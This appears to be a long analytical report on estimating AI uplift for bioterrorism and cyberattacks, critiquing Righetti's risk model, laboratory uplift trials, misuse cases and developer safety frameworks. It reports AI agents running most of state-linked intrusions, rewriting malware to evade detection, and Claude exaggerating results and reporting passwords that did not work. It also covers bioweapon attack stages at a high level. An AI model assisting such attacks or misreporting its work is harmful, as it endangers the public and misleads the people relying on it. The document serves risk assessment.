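Laboratory success depends on how long a person keeps trying. Righetti assumes that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. This roughly fits past terrorist plots, although analysts often had to guess from press reports how long the preparations took. Righetti also found that people give up on diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions at broadly similar rates, but this is weak evidence of how terrorists behave.

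The median respondent in a survey of experts and forecasters gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success with three months of effort, 3.5% with six and 7% with a year. Combining these figures with the drop-out rates gives the overall chance of success:

(0.16 × 0.8%) + (0.08 × 3.5%) + (0.08 × 7%) ≈ 1%

The three terms cover people who stop between three and six months, between six and twelve months, and after at least a year. More than half of the total comes from the few who last a year.

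The same arithmetic suggests that the 11% figure for AI is probably too high. Righetti adds the ten-point gain from the three-month trial directly to the overall success rate, raising it from 1% to 11%. But trial participants have a financial incentive to continue, while two thirds of would-be attackers would give up before three months. If 11% of those who stopped between three and six months succeeded, about 58% of those who continued longer would also have to succeed for the overall rate to reach 11%. Otherwise, AI would have to let many people succeed in less than three months. Either is possible, but the trial result wouldn't show it.

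Specialists also disagree about the starting point. Some stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned from practice and mentors rather than from text. They note that new students can need months to carry out a procedure even under supervision. Others reply that many examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and methods have since become simpler and better documented. Righetti's interviewees ranged from those who thought even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialty to those who thought most novices could succeed. An earlier assessment by 12 experts put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. Righetti knew of no public study measuring how well novices do at laboratory work.

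Righetti has a good answer to the argument from tacit knowledge in the AI scenario. The threshold is a result in a real laboratory, so nobody has to assume that a chatbot can teach manual skills. If it can't, participants with AI will do no better than those without it, and the model will not cross the threshold. This doesn't support the 1% baseline, which is still a judgement.

### Success outside the laboratory

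A person who can make a virus in a well-equipped laboratory might still attract the attention of the police, or fail to obtain materials or cause the first infections. Righetti estimated the chance of overcoming these obstacles from very different kinds of crime. In one database, 263 of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon succeeded, but only 21 of 82 attempts by individuals did. Two of 32 known plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These success rates range from 6% to 78%.

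People who have already succeeded at the laboratory work are probably more capable than average, so their chances should be higher. Righetti writes that this justifies raising the estimate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but the tables use 26% in some places and 33% in others.

### How many people would try

Willingness is the hardest factor to estimate. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, prefer simpler weapons and don't want to kill their own supporters, so an epidemic is a poor choice for them. But some doomsday cults and people who hate humanity might want one, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect. Several experts Righetti interviewed considered attempts plausible about once in a generation.

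The estimates in the table imply far more attempts than have been recorded. If the rates apply to everyone in each group, biologists would make 0.045 attempts a year, STEM graduates 0.6 and everyone else 2, for a worldwide total of about 2.6. The database of terrorist attempts contains only 13 cases in about 30 years of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins, and few of those people wanted an epidemic.

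Part of the difference seems to come from an arithmetic error. One of Righetti's comparisons uses the 32 plots against American presidents over almost 80 years. With an average of 175 million adults, this is one plot a year for every 400 million people, as an appendix to the report correctly states. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million, which is about 30 times too high. The appendix also estimates that, overall, one person in a billion would seriously try each year, compared with 30 in a billion for STEM graduates in the main model.

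The true rate may also be higher than the appendix suggests, because police don't publicise every plot they stop and some people give up before anyone notices. Experts told Righetti that, for one poison, the number of people in the United States who intend to use it may be more than 30 times the number of public incidents. The median survey answer for people without specialist training was about one in ten million, a hundred times the appendix's figure. Righetti distrusted the survey on this question because some answers were absurdly high, including two that implied one person in a thousand.

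Righetti acknowledges most of these difficulties and expects further research to reduce the uncertainty only slightly, although government agencies may have private data. This fairly answers the objection that the estimates of intent are subjective, but a factor that could be off by 30 or 100 times limits what a developer can learn from the final probability.

### From a release to an epidemic

An attacker might choose a virus that doesn't spread well, or health authorities might contain the outbreak. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that a known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that the outbreak then grows into an epidemic. The product is 16%, which the model rounds up to 20%. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it could help attackers, so outsiders can't fully check this factor. Survey respondents were split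 into two groups over whether a suitable design exists, and an average of 20% represents neither group well.

Righetti estimated the number of deaths from the history of natural epidemics. Most estimates based on this history average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so much of the expected harm comes from very rare disasters. Righetti settled on 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

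### Multiplying the numbers by hand

Using the rounded values in the table, the expected number of successful releases per year without further AI help is:

- Biologists: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million = 0.0060
- STEM graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million = 0.0020
- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 per million = 0.0007

The sum is 0.0087. Multiplying it by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives about 0.17% a year, close to the reported 0.15%. With AI, the three lines become 0.0121, 0.0436 and 0.0132, and the result is 1.4%, compared with a reported 1.05%.

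A reader could easily get 2.4% for the AI case by mistake, because the report's summary table labels the operational row as the share of people who would "still be caught or stopped". A more detailed table shows that the row gives success rates. Someone who follows the label and uses 33% for biologists and 67% for the others still gets 0.17% for the baseline, by coincidence, so checking the baseline doesn't reveal the mistake.

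Rounding explains much of the remaining gap. The AI case comes to 1.1% if operational success is 26% instead of 33%, and would be about 2% with the 50% that Righetti mentions in the text.

The reported figures are also medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, which can differ from the product of the best guesses. For example, the best guess is that 20% of biologists would succeed in the laboratory, but the middle of the 5% to 50% range is about 16% on a logarithmic scale. Several such differences lower the simulated result. Adding the groups together raises it, because an unusually high value in one group is enough to increase the total. The simulated chances of an attack in a year are 0.35% for biologists, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together is about 1%.

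The difference matters more for deaths. Multiplying the reported 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the report gives 2,000. With AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000, but the report gives 14,000. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, which a few disastrous outcomes can raise a lot without changing the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal curve, as most of the inputs roughly do, the average is about four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. The headline figures therefore probably understate the expected deaths implied by Righetti's assumptions, even if some of those assumptions are too pessimistic.

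### Where the increase comes from

Changing the factors one at a time shows how much of the increase rests on the laboratory trial:

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic, by hand |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Laboratory success of biologists also doubles | 0.69% |
| Laboratory success of everyone else also rises tenfold | 0.81% |
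| Willingness also doubles among people without a doctorate | 1.4% |

The trial would measure only the change for STEM graduates, which accounts for a third of the increase. The rest depends on assumptions about people who weren't in the trial, and almost half comes from assuming that more people will try once they know AI can help. This is plausible, but several reviewers considered it too speculative to include.

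The results are also sensitive to the discrepancy between the main text and the appendix. If one person in a billion outside the group of biologists would attempt an attack without AI, and two in a billion would with it, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.12% to 0.3%. AI would then make an epidemic about two and a half times as likely, instead of eight times.

The model leaves operational success unchanged, although better planning is half of the AI scenario. Righetti reasons that people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less capable than those who succeed today, so they would fail more often at everything else, but that AI help with planning would roughly make up for this. The model therefore doesn't separately estimate the effect of crossing the planning threshold.

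Righetti assumes that if AI or another tool also crossed the discovery threshold, a release would cause an epidemic 30% of the time instead of 20%, and an epidemic would kill 10 million people on average instead of 2.5 million. Most of the additional deaths come from the higher death toll per epidemic.

### What other forecasters think

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. The table compares Righetti's medians with the specialists' and shows 90% ranges in brackets.

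| Estimate | Baseline | With laboratory and planning help | With discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 1.3% (0.17–15%) |
| Yearly chance, specialists | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Deaths a year, specialists | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

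Across all eleven reviewers, the median chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6% with laboratory and planning help, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Righetti concludes that the reviewers' estimates are similar to the report's, which is true given how wide the ranges are. But a developer needs to know the added risk, and the estimates of that differ more. Righetti's medians imply 12,000 additional deaths a year, compared with 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the specialists alone. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor".

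The gap between the estimates affects whether the scenario reaches OpenAI's $100 billion threshold for severe harm. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, in line with American government practice, so 12,000 deaths come to about $105 billion. On the same basis, the reviewers' estimate comes to about $53 billion and the specialists' to $18 billion. At $3 million per death, a value more suitable for the whole world according to the report's appendix, even Righetti's estimate falls to $36 billion. However, OpenAI's definition also covers death or serious injury to thousands of people, so 12,000 deaths would meet it whatever their dollar value.

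The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their answers may have stayed close to it and repeated its errors, such as the one about presidential assassinations. A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. According to Righetti, their median was about 0.3% a year for an epidemic caused by people, rising to about 2% in the AI scenario closest to the one with laboratory and planning help. These figures include laboratory accidents, which may partly explain why they are higher.

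The survey and the model both show a roughly sevenfold increase. This agreement gives the model some support, but the two are not fully independent, because Righetti used the same survey to estimate persistence and laboratory success.

Agreement among forecasters can't replace a record of past events. If the true chance of such an epidemic were 1% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 years. Forecasters therefore can't use history to determine whether 0.1% or 1% is closer to the truth. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

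Righetti replies that developers have to make decisions anyway, and that explicit numbers at least let people see which assumptions they disagree about. The model does this well because anyone can replace an estimate and see the effect. The slip in the assassination figures would have been much harder to find in an argument made only in words. The model is less useful for deciding whether a risk is just above or just below a fixed limit.

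### A scenario in stages without a final number

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, describes a similar scenario but stops short of estimating the risk. It has four levels of attacker: a novice with a basic scientific education, a semi-skilled person, an expert team, and a state. The novice using a known agent corresponds most closely to the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All four levels go through the same six stages:

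| Stage | Main barrier |
|---|---|
| Choosing and planning | Information |
| Acquiring materials | Physical obstacles and screening |
| Modifying the agent | Tacit knowledge |
| Preparing it for use | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Physical and operational obstacles |
| Evading detection | Institutions |

As in the cyberattack models, the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, which limits how much help with a single stage can raise it. For illustration, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at planning and a 2% chance of succeeding at delivery. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would only double the overall probability, while one that raised the chance of delivery to 20% would multiply it by ten. Chatbots mostly make information easier to get, so large improvements in their answers may add little risk as long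 as the physical stages remain very difficult.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* qualifies this reassurance. An attacker may have several ways to get through a stage and needs only one to work. If two independent ways each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. An analyst who considers only one will underestimate the risk.

The list of stages has weaknesses too. Screening of DNA orders appears under both acquisition and evasion, so an analyst could count the same barrier twice. An attacker who uses a known agent may not need to modify it. The modification stage should then have a probability of 100%, since a lower value would make the attack look harder than it is.

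The two models divide the same attack into different factors. Righetti uses one factor for making the virus, which a trial can measure, and another for most of the practical obstacles. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* separates the obstacles, which makes it easier to see where AI might help, but gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm from each. It concludes that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical limit for biological risk. That caution seems right for a rule that regulators would enforce, given how much Righetti's result depends on a guess about willingness. But a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards still needs at least a rough estimate.

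Existing tests of AI models mostly cover planning and the parts of modification that depend on information. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with preparing a biological agent for use or delivering it. In Righetti's model, releasing the virus is part of operational success, the factor that stays the same when AI improves.

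## What trials, tests and real cases show about the help AI gives attackers

The cyber and biological scenarios both assume that many would-be attackers lack skill and that AI can supply it. Researchers can test this through uplift studies or by examining what attackers have already done with AI. The evidence on biology comes mostly from trials with harmless materials, while the evidence on hacking comes mostly from real attacks.

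### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to get common bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one without it.

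With groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference. If four of the ten people would have succeeded with or without AI, there was a 26% chance that at least three of them would be in the AI group. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

The pilot was more informative about how AI goes wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should describe where people get stuck rather than aim for statistical significance. Developers can use these descriptions to see where safeguards would help, but not to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in percentage points, such as the one Righetti proposed for laboratory skill.

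Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did aim for statistical significance. Righetti was one of the senior authors. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

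Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. They received a goal for each task and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Almost everybody had expected more successes and a clear advantage for AI:

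| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better at growing cells. Its success rate was 69%, compared with 55% for the internet group, and it succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

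### What a null result can rule out

The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, it would detect the effect 73% of the time.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the nine successes gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI of about ten percentage points worse to seven points better. Righetti's ten-point threshold is above this range. The trial was shorter than the one Righetti proposed and was not limited to STEM graduates, but its result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models had crossed that threshold.

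Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Righetti's baseline is that 1% of STEM graduates could make a virus, and at the top of the range that share would rise to 2.6%. This is far less than a ten-point gain, but it would still more than double the number who could.

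The trial gave novices a laboratory and three separate tasks, and they didn't have to buy equipment, hide their work or combine the tasks into one project. This made the trial easier than a real attack, so 6.6% is not a good estimate of how many untrained people could make a dangerous virus. But the participants had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could continue for a year.

The null result from 2025 can't show that the models of late 2026 give novices little help. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and much stronger models have come out since. But a team could repeat the same tasks with newer models and use the 2025 result as a baseline to measure the change.

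In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if such a repeat found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. Righetti's formula would multiply the risk from those novices by five. The two estimates are compatible because human-caused outbreaks also include laboratory accidents and attacks by people who are already skilled.

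### Wrong answers and unasked questions

The result is surprising because the same models do so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The participants could use o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

One explanation is that experts write the test questions. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and that heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

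The models also gave bad advice. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, a computer task that requires no manual skill. The original records showed that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt. Of those, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

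The manual work looks easier if we count only the 29 people who started with the right pieces and method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and had succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

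Rodriguez, Mak and Admans say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if someone repeats the trial. But a novice who gets the right answer from a model may still misunderstand it or spoil the sample later.

### Biology on a computer

AI helped novices far more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their answers were about four times as accurate as those of people with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9).

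Expert results were available for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants also knew which group they were in, as in the laboratory trial, which may have affected how hard they tried. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

The models often did better alone than with a novice, evidently because people added mistakes or failed to get the best answers out of the models. This weakness could shrink as people gain experience, and it matters less when an AI agent works alone. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on three such tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and getting around the screening of DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, though they did worse when they had to reason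 in new ways instead of using published knowledge. In three trials, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the intended DNA.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that AI mainly improves digital work and has less effect on physical work. It also warns against comparing the sizes of the effects directly, because the studies use such different tasks. A model can multiply accuracy by four in one trial and make no clear difference in another because only the second required people to handle living cells, not because of chance.

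### Plans on paper

In a third kind of trial, people write an attack plan and experts grade it. Most early results showed no significant benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues cite a 100-participant test in which OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to how workable the plans were.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial at Amazon. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. For most of these attacks, participants needed some college-level knowledge of the subject but could not have a degree in it. One group used an AI model from the start, another used only ordinary internet searches, and a third wrote a plan without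 AI and improved it with AI the next day. The experts didn't know which group had written each plan.

The experts judged some instructions in the AI-assisted plans to be as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. An impressive plan is therefore poor evidence of uplift until someone compares it with what similar people can write without the model.

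A smaller trial lacked that check. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with an existing Chinese model called Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

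Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it compared the two models and did not measure uplift. The scores of zero suggest that most novices make no progress in an afternoon even with AI. The score of 56 matters because bioterrorism threat models focus on a few unusually capable or persistent people. A developer should want to know how that participant did it and whether they could have done it without AI. Using another company's model as the baseline also risks the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release adds little to the last.

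### How much practical skill an attacker needs

Critics of claims about biological risk have long argued that information is not the main obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the available research and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. It concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The laboratory trial fits this view well. Participants had eight weeks with unfiltered models that had beaten experts on written tests, yet they finished no more projects than participants who used internet searches.

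Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia and six other SecureBio scientists drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
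| Carrying out a whole procedure in order | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Solving problems that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. To show that many people can learn these, they note that the United States awarded 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems.

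These numbers are less persuasive than they look because most of those students had teachers. Learning a skill in a class doesn't show that people can learn it alone and in secret. The laboratory trial is better evidence for Jia and colleagues, though it supports only part of their argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, which many researchers had assumed takes a mentor. But very few completed all three core tasks, as one would expect if a whole procedure takes months to learn.

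The rest of the dispute depends on which skills a real attack requires. Researchers have good reason not to publish that, so public evidence can't settle it. The critics' position is harder to defend than it was in 2024. The notebooks show that some failures blamed on poor laboratory skills began with a wrong choice made at a computer, and AI has improved most at that kind of work. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis in which recent models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, although accurate guidance doesn't guarantee a successful experiment.

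Machines may eventually do some of the manual work as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and repaired failed equipment. It has also worked only with DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the published study doesn't show that novices could use it for anything dangerous.

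### Five cases with unknown intentions

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) summarises the five cases the company described, which include research on bird flu, on the family of viruses that causes smallpox, and on toxins from venom. The users had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research.

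In one case, someone wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The proposed research would have made the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. According to WDBO, Anthropic said such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous.

Anthropic said it could not be certain that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and their purpose was hard to judge because the research behind a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen, as Volz explains in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Their attempts to hide the work are suspicious, but scientists in a country where Claude is unavailable would have to hide their location even if their research were harmless. People running a secret weapons programme would also be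 unlikely to describe its aims in a grant application, although a state could fund one through ordinary-looking grants.

Anthropic also counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. It would be a mistake to treat these as attempted attacks, or to use them in Righetti's estimate of how many people would attempt one. The cases also don't show how much Claude helped, because the users were already scientists and nobody knows what they would have achieved without it.

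Both laboratory trials tested novices, but Anthropic's cases involved trained researchers, who can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. AI might help such people more than it helps novices, or it might mostly save them time. A laboratory trial with trained biologists could test this.

### Hackers who used Claude

In its best-known hacking case, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model write programs and run commands, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

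By the following September, this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from lone individuals to state services.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It used AI at every stage, from researching victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected its malware, AI agents changed the malware until the products no longer detected it. This is evidence against one result of SaferAI's models, in which AI tools slowed down elite spies. It also suggests that such models should include avoiding detection as a separate step.

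Other cases involved criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of these criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, the criminals started with a single stolen credential and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

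Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases give stronger support to the claim that small teams can now carry out large attacks. The Russian group was skilled before it used Claude, and ShinyHunters was already known for major thefts, so for them AI mainly replaced labour. Anthropic also mentions a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI models to attack many victims, which is closer to AI supplying missing skill. But the company can't observe what any of these people would have done without AI.

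Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which it says aren't typical, and it sees only what people do with its own models. The cases show what some attackers can now do, but not how common such attacks are or how much damage AI adds in total. But they suggest that SaferAI's simulated experts, who expected AI to have little effect on the number of attacks, may have underestimated how much labour AI saves.

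### Claude Mythos and the limits of past cases

Almost none of this misuse involved the best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Mythos or the related Claude Fable models and credits its safeguards, but limited access may also explain this. Few people could use Mythos at first, because in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Records of attacks up to August 2026 therefore mostly show what people could do with weaker models.

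For the strongest models, researchers have to rely more on tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

An attacker who can't find new flaws can still exploit known ones before users install the fixes, as the makers of WannaCry did. AI that got better only at exploiting flaws would therefore increase the risk of a destructive worm. It would help defenders less, because they most need help finding flaws and fixing them before anyone else knows about them.

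### Frequent attacks and rare ones

Cybercrime leaves a lot of evidence. Victims report losses, security companies analyse malware, and AI developers can see part of what attackers ask for. If SaferAI's ransomware models are badly wrong, researchers should eventually be able to tell from the number of attacks. Nobody can check Righetti's model this way, because no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic. Researchers can only test parts of the process with harmless substitutes and then judge how those parts would fit together.

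The biological laboratory trials, however, assigned access to AI at random, so a large enough difference between the groups would show that AI caused it. Hacking cases cover complete attacks against real defences but have no comparison group. If ransomware attacks double next year, analysts will still have to work out how much of the increase came from AI and how much from a new criminal group or flaws in popular software.

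The largest cyber scenarios, like the biological one, have few recent real cases to study. Major worms are now rare and no cyberattack has caused a blackout close to the one in the $100 billion scenario, so researchers can learn little about either from records of ordinary cybercrime. They could also run randomised trials for parts of these attacks, such as developing a powerful exploit. Such a trial would need only isolated computers and enough willing hackers, without the living cells or specialised laboratory that a biological trial requires.

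## What developers and regulators do to identify risks

Most large AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that state which catastrophic risks they look for and what they will do when they find one. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the next year, a group of developers promised to write their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve that have done so and six that have not.

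Under most frameworks, the company picks a few risk areas, such as cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold in each. It then tests new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards or delays the release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

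Under this system, a company identifies risks mainly when it draws up the list. Later tests measure how close a model has come to a listed danger, so they can't reveal a danger that the list leaves out.

### How OpenAI applied a threshold to Astra

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It calls its thresholds High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

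On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

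Two days later OpenAI released the model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points to much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The company also restricted the model's most powerful cyber tools. It acknowledged that this would prevent some businesses and agencies from doing legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

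The threshold worked well as a warning, because OpenAI acted while still unsure what Astra could do. But the threshold describes only a capability. To release the model, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, which depends on who might attack and how. Protecting against a criminal group that has months to find a way around the model's refusals requires different safeguards than protecting against a state that steals the model.

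Accidents and attacks can also prompt a company to act. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to revise the whole framework by mid-August, and that its new monitoring increases computing costs by about 20%.

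### Four lists compared

OpenAI now has a second framework. According to OpenAI (2026), the new document shows how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its own approach. The table combines the two frameworks. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it describes the versions that SaferAI graded in December 2025.

| Developer | Risk areas | What the thresholds describe |
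|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI with the wrong goals; automated research | For weapons, an attacker, the help AI gives and the scale of harm. Separate Risk Reports set out the threat models |
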